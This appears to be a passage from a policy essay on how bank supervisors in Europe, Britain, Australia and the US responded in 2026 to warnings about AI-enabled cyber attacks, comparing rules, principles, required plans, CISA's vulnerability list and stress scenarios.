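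Unlike a household listening for sirens, a bank has staff who can keep a record of past warnings, and it may be sensible for it to act on many that turn out false. If a response costs £1 million and saves £30 million whenever the danger is real, it pays to respond as long as more than one warning in 30 is true. If each response costs £10 million, more than a third of the warnings have to be true. Overseers that ask for cheap precautions can therefore be wrong much more often than those that ask for expensive ones and still be worth heeding.

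Banks also have a harder time telling a false alarm from a true one. A tornado warning expires within the hour, so people soon learn whether it was right. The ESRB warned that malicious actors would "eventually" obtain models as capable as those that defenders were using, and a month in which this doesn't happen cannot disprove the warning. The vague timing protects the ESRB from embarrassment but also prevents it from building a record of being right. LeClerc and Joslyn's result suggests that overseers should give a probability and a period, as forecasters do. None of the three written warnings of 2026 did this.

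Repeated warnings may also tire people. Claudia Buch, chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, attached to the July letter a list of 13 documents on the subject from other bodies, including three by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Each document may be sensible, but the security manager of a medium-sized bank has to find time to read them as well as patch the software.

### What the written warnings asked of banks

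The warnings of 2026 differ a good deal in what they required firms to do.

| Warning | Audience | What a firm had to do | Deadline and follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington meeting, 7 April | Heads of five large American banks | Nothing that officials put in writing | None announced |
| UK joint statement, 15 May | All regulated financial firms | Meet existing rules, with attention to five areas | No deadline; the authorities keep monitoring and talking to industry |
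| ESRB warning, adopted 25 June | Mainly public authorities | Nothing directly | The ESRB reassesses the danger every quarter |
| ECB letter, 7 July | Chief executives of the banks it supervises directly | Submit an action plan | 31 October; supervisors discuss each plan and monitor progress |

In the British statement, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury told firms that they "need to take action" on governance, software flaws, suppliers, protection, and response and recovery, but added in a footnote that the note is "not intended to introduce new expectations". *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Baker McKenzie, reconciles the two by explaining that the rules are the same but the statement signals how the FCA expects firms to interpret them now that frontier AI exists. For example, a patching schedule that satisfied the rules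 in 2024 might not satisfy them today.

The ESRB addressed its warning chiefly to other overseers. It asked authorities to reflect the danger in their supervision and to ensure that banks' boards were committed to dealing with it. It was unusually frank in listing the capability of authorities themselves among four areas of weakness. Its description of the problem is the most specific of the three. Software makers usually have about 90 days to correct a flaw before its discoverer makes it public. If AI finds many critical flaws at once, a bank may have to choose between leaving some of them open and installing patches it has not tested properly.

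Buch's letter to banks, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), went furthest. Each bank had to assess the threat and write a plan with specific measures, resources, responsible people and dates. The ECB wanted banks to patch faster, detect attacks better and check their suppliers in the short term, and then to replace outdated systems and prepare better for recovery. It also told them to address without delay the weaknesses supervisors had already identified, including those from a 2024 cyber stress test. The detailed actions in the annex were only "for consideration", so each bank could largely decide what went into its plan.

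Buch's letter politely says that the ECB "is calling on" banks to prepare a plan, which they "should" submit. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, nonetheless treats this as a requirement because it builds on the EU's binding law on digital resilience. The firm expects national supervisors to demand something similar of smaller banks. Pape (2026) points out in *ECB tells banks* that the letter also covers the European units of JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley. The heads of three of those four banks had been at the Treasury in April. The European units now had a written demand with a deadline, while any instructions to their American parent companies remained private.

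A deadline partly solves the problem of disbelief, because a bank has to answer whether or not it believes the warning. But an unconvinced bank can write an impressive plan and then do as little of it as possible, so much will depend on how closely the ECB's teams follow up.

On 9 November, nine days after the deadline, the ECB told the finance ministers of the euro countries in its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026) that it was assessing the plans to find areas for improvement and would share feedback on good practices with the industry. The overview gave no figures and did not describe the quality of the plans.

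A separate result suggests that the plans had plenty to cover. The ECB's latest annual review of banks found deficiencies in cyber security and IT at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). These figures don't measure the quality of the plans, and some of the deficiencies could be fairly minor. Because the criticism applies to about nine in ten banks, any one of them has little reason to feel singled out.

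### Whether a warning changes a firm's legal position

A bank that has received a warning can no longer say it did not know. Shah argues that this could matter under three parts of American law, even though the officials created no new duty on 7 April.

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Their directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to the board's attention, and must not ignore the warning signs it produces. Shareholders can sue directors who fail to do so. Shah notes that no court has decided whether a personal warning from the Treasury Secretary counts as such a sign. A court would probably give it some weight, but shareholders would still have to show bad faith, not just carelessness. In 2022, Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed such a claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company that had suffered one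 of the most damaging hacks on record.

Public companies must also disclose material cyber security risks to investors under a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule. If Treasury officials warn a bank's chief executive of a serious danger and the bank's filings do not change, investors may later ask why. The bank might have a good answer, such as that it had already disclosed the risk of attacks using AI, but a record of what the officials said would make that answer easier to prove.

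The third route is a law against unfair business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used against companies with unreasonably poor security. Whether security is reasonable depends partly on what the company knew, so a warning raises the standard it must meet. Shah applies this argument to the banks at the meeting, but the law exempts banks from FTC enforcement. Banking agencies can enforce the same prohibition against banks, so the argument would work better if one of them adopted it, or if it were used against a non-bank lender or a software supplier.

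A warning may matter more to a bank's supervisor than to a court. An American examiner issuing a matter requiring attention could cite the warning as evidence that harm was reasonably foreseeable, but not that the bank had departed from accepted standards. In Britain and the EU, a supervisor can more easily cite the statement or the letter as evidence of what the rules already required.

All this gives a cautious chief executive some reason to avoid hearing a warning, or to hear it only when nobody is taking notes. An overseer can weaken that incentive by stating in writing what response it would consider sensible. A bank that followed the advice could then cite the document in its defence.

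## Detailed rules or broad principles

In July 2026, the European Central Bank wrote to banks demanding a plan but let them decide most of its contents. It could instead have ordered every bank to install critical patches within three days. That would have been prescriptive supervision, which tells firms which specific measures to take, often with deadlines. Principles-based supervision sets the required outcome or standard, such as repairing weaknesses before attackers can use them, and lets the firm decide how to meet it.

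The usual argument for broad principles is that firms know their own business best. That argument is weaker when the overseer has seen a danger that firms have not, because a bank cannot choose the right defence against an attack it has never heard of. But choosing a specific measure also requires knowledge of the bank's own systems, which the overseer usually lacks.

### Better knowledge as a reason to regulate

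A government can control a risky activity by setting safety requirements in advance, or by making whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) argues that four considerations determine which works better: whether the government or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for all the harm it caused, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

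Making firms pay for harm afterwards relies on their own estimates of the risk. In the earlier example, a £5 million control would halve the chance of an attack costing the bank £200 million. If the courts also made the bank pay for £200 million of losses to its customers, an attack would cost it £400 million. A bank that expected to bear all of that, but put the chance of an attack at 2% a year, would value the control at £4 million and wrongly decline it. At the true figure of 10%, the control is worth £20 million.

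An overseer that knows the true figure has a reason to step in, but it could just tell the bank. If the bank believes the figure, it will buy the control without an order. Better knowledge is a reason for a rule mainly where telling the firm doesn't work, for example because the evidence is secret or the firm is too small to use it. Some of Shavell's other considerations favour a rule even when both sides know the same things. For example, an attack might leave a bank too poor to compensate anyone, and customers may never discover which company lost their data.

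Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, finds that neither regulation nor liability alone leads firms to take the right precautions. Regulation falls short because the regulator lacks perfect information, and liability does because some firms will escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Using both is generally best. For banks, that could mean setting a minimum standard that nearly all of them can sensibly meet and relying on the threat of lawsuits to push those with more to lose beyond it.

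### Who pays to learn about the danger

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards, as when a judge rules on whether somebody drove at a reasonable speed. Kaplow treats detail as a separate matter, since a rule can be very simple and a standard can take many circumstances into account.

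When many firms face the same danger, an overseer that writes a rule in advance studies the danger once for all of them. Under a standard, each firm has to work out for itself what the overseer will later consider good enough.

Suppose a thousand firms would each spend £200,000 studying a danger, or £200 million in all. An overseer could write one rule for £5 million. But the rule wastes £1 million at each firm it does not fit, perhaps on a control that the firm's old systems cannot use. If *s* is the share of firms that it does not fit, the total cost of the rule in millions of pounds is

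5 + (1,000 × *s*)

This reaches £200 million when *s* is 19.5%. The rule is cheaper if the share of misfit firms is below that, assuming it protects the other firms as well as their own studies would have.

The break-even share also depends on the number of firms. With a hundred firms, it falls to 15%. With 25, the separate studies would cost £5 million in total, the same as writing the rule, so the rule is the worse choice if it fits even one firm badly. Shared learning is therefore a good argument for giving rules to the thousands of firms that deploy AI, but a poor one for giving them to the handful of companies that develop frontier models, though there may be other reasons to do that.

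A rule also fits fewer firms as it ages, because attackers change their methods and firms replace their systems. If the share of firms that the rule in the example didn't fit started at 5% and rose by one percentage point a month, it would pass the break-even share in the fifteenth month. An overseer that has to consult the public before changing a formal rule may take longer than that to replace it. But the firms' own studies would also go out of date, and repeating them would cost another £200 million, compared with perhaps £5 million for a new rule. So a fast-changing danger is a strong reason to avoid detailed rules only when the overseer can't revise them quickly.

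Now suppose the overseer already understands the danger, and that £150,000 of each firm's £200,000 would go on understanding it and £50,000 on working out what it means for the firm's own systems. The overseer could publish its analysis for the same £5 million, and each firm would then need to spend only the £50,000.

| Approach | Cost to the overseer | Cost to the thousand firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
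| A principle alone, with each firm studying everything | None | £200 million | £200 million |
| One rule that does not fit 10% of firms | £5 million | £100 million | £105 million |
| A principle, with the overseer's analysis published | £5 million | £50 million | £55 million |

The rule is now the cheapest choice only if it is a poor fit for fewer than 5% of firms. An overseer that knows more about the hazard can thus have a weaker case for ordering specific measures, because it can share with firms the knowledge that is expensive to acquire.

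This depends on firms reading the analysis, believing it and doing their own part. A firm that skips the £50,000 study saves money but stays exposed, and its supervisor may not notice. A supervisor can much more easily check whether a firm has installed a particular patch. But a supervisor that waits to see what firms choose learns something about their costs before deciding what is good enough. Firms that guessed wrong then have to pay for changes.

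### What happens to principles in practice

In 2005 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, fined Citigroup £4 million for a trade that broke no specific rule and made it give up its £9.96 million profit. Five of the bank's London traders had built a program that sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds. They then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The orders disrupted several markets for days and closed at least one. Nobody writing the rules had imagined such a strategy, so the FSA relied on two general principles, which required firms to act with due care and to control their risks adequately.

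Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, uses this story as an example of how principles work best, by protecting a regulator from its own lack of foresight. In that case the firm was ahead of the regulator. An overseer that already knows of a danger needs this protection less. Its problem is that firms don't know what to do, and several of Black's seven paradoxes make this problem worse.

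An overseer can give a broad principle a precise meaning without telling firms. London's junior stock market, for example, had no written rule on how much of its stock a company had to offer the public, but the exchange expected at least 10%. Companies there had advisers who knew this, but if a bank supervisor has privately decided that "timely" patching means within a week, its banks may have nobody to tell them.

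Principles are also supposed to communicate better than rules because they state their purpose in ordinary words, but this advantage can shrink once regulators explain them in speeches, policy papers and reviews. The FSA produced so much material about treating customers fairly that compliance staff searched officials' speeches for hints of what it wanted.

Firms that are free to choose their own methods often choose conservative ones, because they can't be sure what enforcers will accept. This could matter a good deal for AI. For example, a bank may keep a slow manual process for approving patches because it fears how a supervisor would react if an automated one failed. Regulators can become conservative too, especially when politicians give them little support for tough action.

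The other three paradoxes concern the firm's internal controls, its ethics and its relationship with the regulator:

- Principles give a firm's compliance department more to do and more influence, but they can overload a department that was weak to begin with.
- They can encourage people to think about what is right, but they also lead the firm to treat compliance as one more risk to weigh, which can stifle that habit.
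- They can build trust between the firm and the regulator, but they hardly work at all unless some trust already exists.

Detailed rules share many of these problems, so Black does not conclude that they are better. She favours layering the two, with rules where firms need certainty and principles to catch conduct the rules miss. After the financial crisis, Black wrote in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (2010) that the reputation of principles had taken "a severe battering" and that detailed rules "did not fare much better".

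Two points in her account help an overseer that knows more than its firms. The first is that clear rules work best on firms that neither know what they should do nor want to do it, because the supervisor can tell them. Firms that have not heard of a new danger lack the knowledge but not necessarily the will, and good guidance may be enough for the willing ones. The second is that the FSA had found a way to give guidance without turning it into a rule. It "confirmed" some guidance written by industry groups, which gave certainty to the firms it suited, because following it helped to protect them from enforcement. The FSA also promised not to use a departure from the guidance against a firm, so firms that it did not suit were no worse off.

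### Making firms write plans

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) compare a middle course, in which the regulator requires firms to plan, with two more familiar methods. A regulator can specify the equipment or steps that firms must use, which works well if firms are similar and their technology is stable. It can instead specify a result, such as a limit on emissions, if it can measure the result cheaply. They argue that where firms differ and results are hard to measure, the regulator may do better to make each firm analyse its own risks and write procedures to control them.

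Bank security seems to belong in this last group. Banks' systems differ greatly and keep changing, and a year without a serious breach may only mean that nobody attacked.

American food regulation shows how the method works. Government inspectors used to look at and smell meat in processing plants, which rarely reveals harmful microbes. Since new regulations in 1996, the Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry plants to go through these steps:

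1. List the hazards at each stage of processing.
2. Find the points in the process where the plant can control them.
3. Set a limit at each point, such as a minimum value that the process must reach.
4. Check the limits on a schedule, correct any failure and keep records for inspectors.

The plant chooses the limits and the equipment. Regulators publish guides with examples of hazards and responses, but the guides do not bind anyone.

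Coglianese and Lazer assume that a firm can generally work out how to reach a social goal more easily than the government can. With a new AI model that can hack, this is probably true of choosing controls but not of identifying the hazard. A bank that has to list its own hazards will leave out those it doesn't know about, and may still produce a plan that looks thorough. The overseer therefore has to tell banks what the hazard is and make their plans address it, as the ECB did in July.

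Firms can also write a plan and ignore it. Massachusetts requires companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to track them, plan how to use less and have a state-authorised planner certify the plan. It does not require them to carry out the plan. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms are unlikely to implement costly plans in the public interest unless the regulator finds a way to ensure that they do.

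The results of such laws are nonetheless encouraging. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, some of them in the 14 states that adopted planning requirements for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Plants subject to the requirements cut their total toxic releases by more than other plants did and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

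The 14 states chose to pass these laws, so their plants might have been improving faster anyway. The plants also reported their own releases. Bennear's result shows that planning requirements can change what firms do, but bank supervisors will find it much harder to tell whether theirs have, because a bank cannot count the attacks its plan prevented the way a chemical plant can weigh its releases.

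### A list that binds some and advises others

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public list of software vulnerabilities that attackers are already using. CISA's directive *BOD 22-01* required federal agencies to fix each listed vulnerability by a deadline. The list and deadlines are only advice for companies, so comparing agencies with companies offers a rough test of how much it matters whether a requirement is binding.

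CISA's lead here is in hazard knowledge. Researchers discover tens of thousands of vulnerabilities every year, and an organisation that tries to fix them all may leave the dangerous ones until last. Bitsight, a company that scans for security weaknesses, reports in *A Global View of CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) that CISA found attackers were using fewer than 4% of known vulnerabilities. A single company sees only the attacks on itself, so it could not easily work out which vulnerabilities those were.

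The list also avoids much of the problem in the misfit example. Each instruction to repair a flaw in a product applies only to organisations that use that product, and most of them can follow it. CISA adds entries as attackers start exploiting new flaws, so the list as a whole doesn't go out of date as a fixed rule would.

Bitsight examined 1.4 million organisations. The median repair took 174 days for listed vulnerabilities, according to The Record, and 621 days for unlisted ones, according to The Register. The list's admirers can point out that organisations repaired listed flaws much faster, and its critics can point out that those repairs still typically took nearly six months.

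The list probably caused only part of the difference. Criminals are already using the listed flaws, so organisations are likely to hear about them from software makers and the news as well. Listed flaws may also be more severe on average. Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* reports a smaller gap between flaws of similar severity. Organisations repaired critical flaws 2.6 times faster if they were on the list, and high-severity flaws 1.8 times faster. They repaired listed flaws known from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, 2.5 times faster than other listed flaws. Both groups were on the list, so organisations were evidently responding to what they knew about the danger as well as to the listing.

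Federal agencies, for which the deadlines were binding, did better than others. SC Media's *Accelerated patching found with CISA KEV catalog-listed flaws* reports that 40% of other organisations met the deadlines and that agencies were 63% more likely to. These figures imply that agencies met about 65% of theirs. Dark Reading's account of the same study also puts agencies ahead, but it gives 40% as the share of listed flaws that organisations fixed on time and says agencies were 65% faster than all other sectors.

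The deadlines were tighter than most organisations manage. The Register says agencies typically had 21 days, and ITPro's *CISA gives civilian agencies two weeks to patch recent security exploits* describes a case where they had 14. CISA has admitted that agencies sometimes miss the deadlines.

The comparison between agencies and other organisations is imperfect because they differ in much more than how binding the deadline is. Agencies have different budgets, software and management, and the other organisations include banks, charities and schools. Technology, insurance and financial firms repaired flaws fastest, so comparing agencies with banks alone might show a smaller gap, or none. Following the same organisations before and after a deadline became binding on them would be more informative.

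With that caution, the evidence suggests that advice from a well-informed overseer speeds up repairs, and that a binding deadline speeds them up further. But agencies apparently still missed about a third of their deadlines, and repairs have fallen behind despite the list, judging by the drop Verizon recorded in 2025. CISA also lists a flaw only once it has reliable evidence that somebody is exploiting it. If attackers can use a new flaw within minutes of its discovery, the list will not help the first victims, and a three-week deadline will be too late for many others.

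### What financial authorities chose in 2026

Financial authorities mostly decided against new rules after Mythos. Crisanto and colleagues reviewed the responses of authorities in eleven jurisdictions and found that they kept their existing cyber security frameworks and asked firms to implement them faster. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to review their defences on the assumption that attacks would come at machine speed and scale. Germany's supervisor, Bafin, set up a division for IT inspections that take far less time than full ones. Japan's Financial Services Agency and central bank formally requested short-term measures. Singapore's monetary authority formed a task force with the banks' association to develop guidance on AI-enabled attacks, among other tasks.

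Crisanto and colleagues do see a need for some specific additions where firms use AI that acts on its own. They mention inventories, logs of what the AI has done, limits on the data and tools it can reach, human approval for high-impact actions, and a reliable way to stop it.

An attack in Mexico supports the view that the old requirements are mostly the right ones. Between December 2025 and February 2026, one attacker using Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 broke into nine government agencies and took data on up to 195 million people. Crisanto and colleagues, drawing on a report by Gambit Security, note that standard measures such as patching, changing passwords and dividing networks could have dealt with many of the weaknesses involved. But the attack took place before Mythos, so it is weaker evidence about models that can find previously unknown flaws, which have no patch.

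A supervisor who asks for faster work leaves open how fast is fast enough. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a British group of financial firms and authorities, expects repair times to shrink from weeks to days and sometimes hours, but its guidance is voluntary. A bank that has cut its repair time from 60 days to 30 can truthfully say it has done what its supervisor asked.

In its April letter, APRA described its framework as principle-based and "technology and vendor agnostic", meaning that it applies whichever AI model or supplier a firm uses. APRA also wants firms to manage the risk in proportion to their size and complexity. It does not argue for this approach at length, but one of its findings helps to justify it. APRA said that differences between organisations' technology made slow repairs a worse problem. A single patching deadline would therefore probably suit many of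 them badly. APRA left open whether it would need to change its policy later.

Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Australian firm Clayton Utz, doubt that the letter is as principle-based as it sounds. In *APRA's AI letter*, they call it the most prescriptive step APRA has taken on AI. APRA expects firms to keep an inventory of their AI tools, trace their suppliers' own suppliers, involve people in high-risk decisions and check AI systems continuously instead of sampling them occasionally. Law firms have some interest in making a regulator's letter sound demanding, but Nixon and colleagues seem to be right, because an examiner can check whether a firm has the inventory.

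APRA's letter is a fairly sensible mixture of detailed rules and broad principles. APRA was specific about things almost any firm can do, such as keeping an inventory, and general about things that depend on a firm's systems, such as how quickly to patch. It also published how it interprets its principles, so firms don't have to guess.

The EU's authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets (the ESAs) were more cautious about prescribing measures. Their *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), published on 31 July, gives 16 examples of measures that firms might take and says that these create no additional requirements. Many of the examples describe a progression rather than a fixed step. A firm might, for instance, start with basic automated scans for weaknesses and move on to continuous scanning by AI. The ESAs suggest automatic patching for high-risk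 systems, but with testing and a way to undo a faulty patch. They reject a "one-size-fits-all approach" as neither proportionate nor efficient.

### The case for more specific rules

Before these models existed, Jonas Schuett and colleagues considered the same choice for frontier AI developers. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), they argued that specific rules give more certainty and are easier to enforce, but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. They recommended that governments start with principles, closely oversee how developers apply them, and probably move towards rules as they learn more. They favoured starting with principles because people understood the risks poorly, safety practices were young and developers were best placed to improve them.

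Some of this has changed for banks and hacking. The AI Security Institute has measured what the models can do, and Crisanto and colleagues describe the necessary defences as well established. By Schuett and colleagues' reasoning, at least a few requirements should now be ready to become rules. The best candidates are those that fit nearly every case, such as keeping an inventory of AI tools, being able to switch off an AI agent, and fixing flaws that attackers are known to be using, unless the firm can explain why it must wait.

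Small firms may gain the most from detailed rules. A large bank can turn a principle into a programme of work, but a lender with two IT staff may not know what a "proportionate" response to frontier AI would be. With a short list of compulsory steps, it would not have to work that out. Supervisors usually apply proportionality by asking less of small firms, which makes sense when their failure would do less damage, but less sense if cheap automated attacks make small targets worthwhile for criminals.

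Banks given a detailed list might do what was on it and stop, which is a reason to keep the general principle in place behind the rules. The authorities may also be right to wait. A rule written around the Mythos tests in April would have been based on results from poorly defended networks, and by December OpenAI's models were completing a much better defended one.

### The banks' request for relief

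Keeping the existing requirements carries risks, because they go out of date too. In *Frontier AI* (2026), a letter to the ECB on 26 May, the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME) argued that some of them were slowing banks' defences. It asked the ECB to delay on-site inspections and the simulated attacks that EU law requires, and to cancel the IT risk questionnaire due in June. AFME said all three take up the time of the specialists who also repair flaws.

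At a meeting on 12 May, the ECB offered to consider temporary relief. In July it postponed the questionnaire instead of cancelling it, but it still wanted prompt fixes for the weaknesses its inspectors had found.

AFME's letter gives no figures for the staff time involved, and banks would like fewer inspections regardless of AI. AFME's argument is convincing for questionnaires, which mostly give the supervisor information the bank already has. It is less convincing for simulated attacks, which can reveal where a real attacker would get in. But a bank with more known flaws than its engineers can fix may gain little this year from a test that finds another twenty.

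AFME's request for more tolerance of downtime during patching is stronger. Expecting uninterrupted service from a bank made sense when it had a few urgent patches a year, but may not when it has a few every week. AFME asked the ECB to ensure its supervisory teams allowed for this. It wanted the ECB to tell banks directly rather than publicly, in case an announcement undermined confidence in the financial system.

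AFME's most difficult request concerns disclosure. It wants banks to be allowed to patch a vulnerability before they tell anyone, even a regulator. It also wants the EU to drop a duty to notify customers at the same time as regulators. It warns that lawmakers otherwise risk "converting transparency obligations into attack surfaces". The danger is real, because a supervisor that collected every bank's unrepaired flaws would be an attractive target for attackers. AFME also asked the ECB for more assurance about the security of its own systems.

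But if the first bank to find a flaw in widely used software says nothing until it has fixed its own systems, the supervisor cannot warn the other banks that use the software. Going by Bitsight's figures, that delay could last for months, although financial firms make repairs faster than most. The supervisor would lose one of its few real advantages in knowledge, its view across many firms. The bank could instead send a brief early notice that names the affected product but leaves out how to exploit the flaw. A leaked notice would still reveal something, but much less than a full report.

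## Stress scenarios set by supervisors

A supervisor can learn what a danger would do to banks by describing an imaginary disaster and making each bank work out how it would cope. Supervisors have used such stress scenarios since the 2008 financial crisis, mainly to test whether banks could survive a deep recession, and more recently to rehearse cyber attacks. The method suits an overseer that understands a hazard better than its banks do, because a bank can work out what an event would cost it without believing that the event is likely.

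### How a scenario joins the two sides' knowledge

A scenario exercise usually goes through four steps:

1. The supervisor describes an event, using its hazard knowledge. For example, an attacker corrupts the records of a company that processes payments for many banks, and the company stops work for ten days.
2. Each bank uses its knowledge of its own exposure and controls to work out which services would stop, what it would do about it and how much it would lose.
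3. The supervisor checks the answers, adds them up and looks for plans that get in each other's way.
4. The supervisor tells the banks what to fix, separately or together.

Suppose three banks use the same payment processor, and each plans to switch to the same backup company if it fails. Each bank expects to lose £10 million from one day's disruption, so the supervisor adds up their estimates and gets £30 million. But the backup company can take only one of them. One bank switches after a day, while the other two wait ten days for the processor to recover and lose £100 million each. The total loss is £210 million, seven times what the banks reported.

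No bank could have caught this mistake, because each knew only its own plan. The backup company may not have known either, if the banks had not reserved space in advance. The supervisor will also miss the mistake if it asks only for losses, since all three figures look reasonable. To catch it, the supervisor also has to ask which backup company each bank would use. It can then press that company to expand, or tell two of the banks to look elsewhere without revealing their competitors' plans.

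The ESRB makes the same point about real banks, which often run the same software and rent from the same suppliers. It considers action by individual firms unlikely to be enough when something they share has a weakness. Shared systems can also fail without an attack. As evidence that operational trouble can spread into core markets, Adrian and colleagues cite a February 2025 outage at TARGET, the euro area central banks' payment and settlement services, and a 2023 fault in the Bank of England's system for large payments.

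A scenario gives both the bank and the overseer a better estimate of the damage an attack would do, but it cannot settle how likely an attack is. In the earlier example, the bank put the chance at 2% a year and the overseer put it at 10%, and they could still disagree after the exercise. But if the bank discovered that an attack would cost it £600 million instead of £200 million, a £5 million control that halved the chance would be worth £6 million a year even on the bank's own figure of 2%.

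### How severe to make the scenario

*Designing Stress Scenarios* (Parlatore and Philippon, 2019) models a stress test as a way for a supervisor to learn about banks' hidden exposures to several risks, such as falling house prices and rising unemployment. A bank's loss in a scenario is the sum, over all the risks, of its exposure times the size of the shock, plus an error. The supervisor chooses the shocks and uses the losses banks report to estimate their exposures. It can then order a bank to reduce a particular exposure, but doing so also has drawbacks.

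Errors in the estimated losses arise partly because banks' own models are imperfect, and they grow as the scenario moves away from ordinary experience. A useful scenario is severe enough for the loss to stand out from the error, but not so severe that the estimate is a guess.

Suppose a bank would lose £10 million for each day its systems were down, and the supervisor wants to learn that daily figure. The numbers are invented, but the errors below grow according to the kind of formula Parlatore and Philippon assume.

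| Imagined outage | True total loss | Typical error in the bank's total | Typical error in the daily figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | £10 million | £10 million | £10 million |
| 5 days | £50 million | £14 million | £2.8 million |
| 20 days | £200 million | £160 million | £8 million |

The five-day outage is the most informative scenario. The banks' answers would be least reliable for the worst case an overseer can imagine, though an overseer that has just learned of an alarming new danger may be tempted to ask about it.

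The paper's main result is that the best scenario depends on what the supervisor already believes, what its remedies cost, and how closely the exposures are related. The supervisor should stress a risk harder if it expects banks to be heavily exposed to it, or if a mistaken order to reduce that risk would be expensive. It should also put more weight on risks that many banks share, because one bank's answer provides information about the others. It should rarely test a single risk and ignore the rest. If remedies are cheap, the supervisor needs to learn less, because it can tell every bank to cut back.

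Parlatore and Philippon also point out that a scenario used to pass or fail banks has to be plausible in a way that a scenario used for learning does not. In the 2022 version of their paper, they describe two uses for the answers. General capital requirements should cover the losses in an adverse scenario, while orders aimed at particular exposures should depend on how the supervisor's remaining uncertainty about those exposures relates to the risks themselves.

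Two of the model's assumptions fit cyber attacks poorly. Banks in the model must answer as well as they can, and can mislead the supervisor only by leaving things out, but a real bank that fears an expensive order may understate its loss, for much the same reason that the water company overstated its costs. The model also simply adds the banks' losses together, so it would give £30 million for the three banks that share one backup company. For cyber attacks, a supervisor needs to see the banks' plans as well as their figures.

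### When publishing the results does harm

In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that information can leave people worse off by making insurance impossible. A hundred households can all protect themselves by agreeing to share the cost of any fire, but if they first learn whose house will burn, the other 99 have no reason to join.

Goldstein and Leitner applied this idea to stress tests in 2018. Their concern, as Parlatore and Philippon summarise it, is that banks lose opportunities to share risk with investors. Suppose three banks have assets worth £14 billion, £10 billion and £6 billion, and each needs £9 billion to pay its debts. Before the test, nobody knows which bank is which, so investors will pay the average of £10 billion for any bank's assets. All three banks can sell their assets and survive. If the supervisor publishes the results, the weakest bank can raise only £6 billion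 and fails.

Publishing nothing is worse when the banks are weaker on average. If their assets are worth £12 billion, £8 billion and £4 billion, investors who cannot tell them apart will pay only £8 billion for each, and all three fail. If the supervisor publishes everything, only the strongest survives. If it names only the weakest, the other two survive, because investors will pay their average value of £10 billion for each. A supervisor may therefore do best by publishing part of what it knows.

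The American stress test of 2009 took place in a crisis, when investors already doubted most large banks. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) notes that observers credit the test's published results with helping to restore confidence. The government had also promised support for banks that needed more capital, so a bank with a bad result would not necessarily collapse.

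Publishing a list of the banks that took longest to restore their systems in a cyber test would also help criminals choose targets. A supervisor can avoid this by publishing general findings and giving each bank its own result in private.

### Whether to keep the test's workings secret

In US stress tests of bank capital, the Federal Reserve runs data about each bank through its own models to estimate losses. For years it kept those models secret so that banks could not exploit their faults. If a bank knows that a model underestimates the risk of some type of loan, it can make more of those loans without fear of failing the test.

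*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) shows that secrecy can also discourage useful lending, because a bank that cannot predict how the model will treat a loan may decide not to make it. Suppose a bank would earn £10 million from lending to small firms, but sees a 30% chance that the loans will make it fail the test under the hidden model, which would cost it £50 million. The expected cost is £15 million, so the bank does not lend. If the supervisor made the test easier and cut that chance to 10%, the expected cost would fall to £5 million and the bank would lend. However, an easier test also allows more weak banks to pass.

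Leitner and Williams find that revealing something about the model can still be best, for example when a shortage of capital does relatively little damage. An earlier draft of their paper gives conditions under which a supervisor should reveal the model completely. Their results don't favor or rule out secrecy in general, because the best choice depends on how much banks would game the test and how much useful lending they would give up, both of which are hard to measure.

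The American tests became predictable despite their secrecy. Glasserman and Tangirala found that, for banks tested in both 2013 and 2014, projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated. Some of this correlation reflects size, because the largest banks lose the most dollars in any recession.

Glasserman and Tangirala's other main finding concerns losses as a percentage of loans, so size cannot explain it. In 2014 the Federal Reserve used an "adverse" and a "severely adverse" scenario. Each described 28 economic variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, so the scenarios could have differed in many ways. For each of the 30 banks, they tried to predict the loss rate on each type of loan in the harsher scenario from the rate in the milder one. On average, a straight line explained 96% of the variation. Bank of America's projected losses, for instance, were a little over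 25% higher in the harsher scenario for every loan category. The harsher scenario therefore added almost no information about which loans were weak.

Glasserman and Tangirala acknowledge that predictable results can be correct, since a bank that makes the same loans every year should get similar results. Less reassuringly, they suggest that results could also be predictable because banks learn to avoid investments that the test penalises and have reasons to align their own risk models with the Federal Reserve's. Real shocks follow a less regular pattern, so they recommend using more scenarios and making them more varied.

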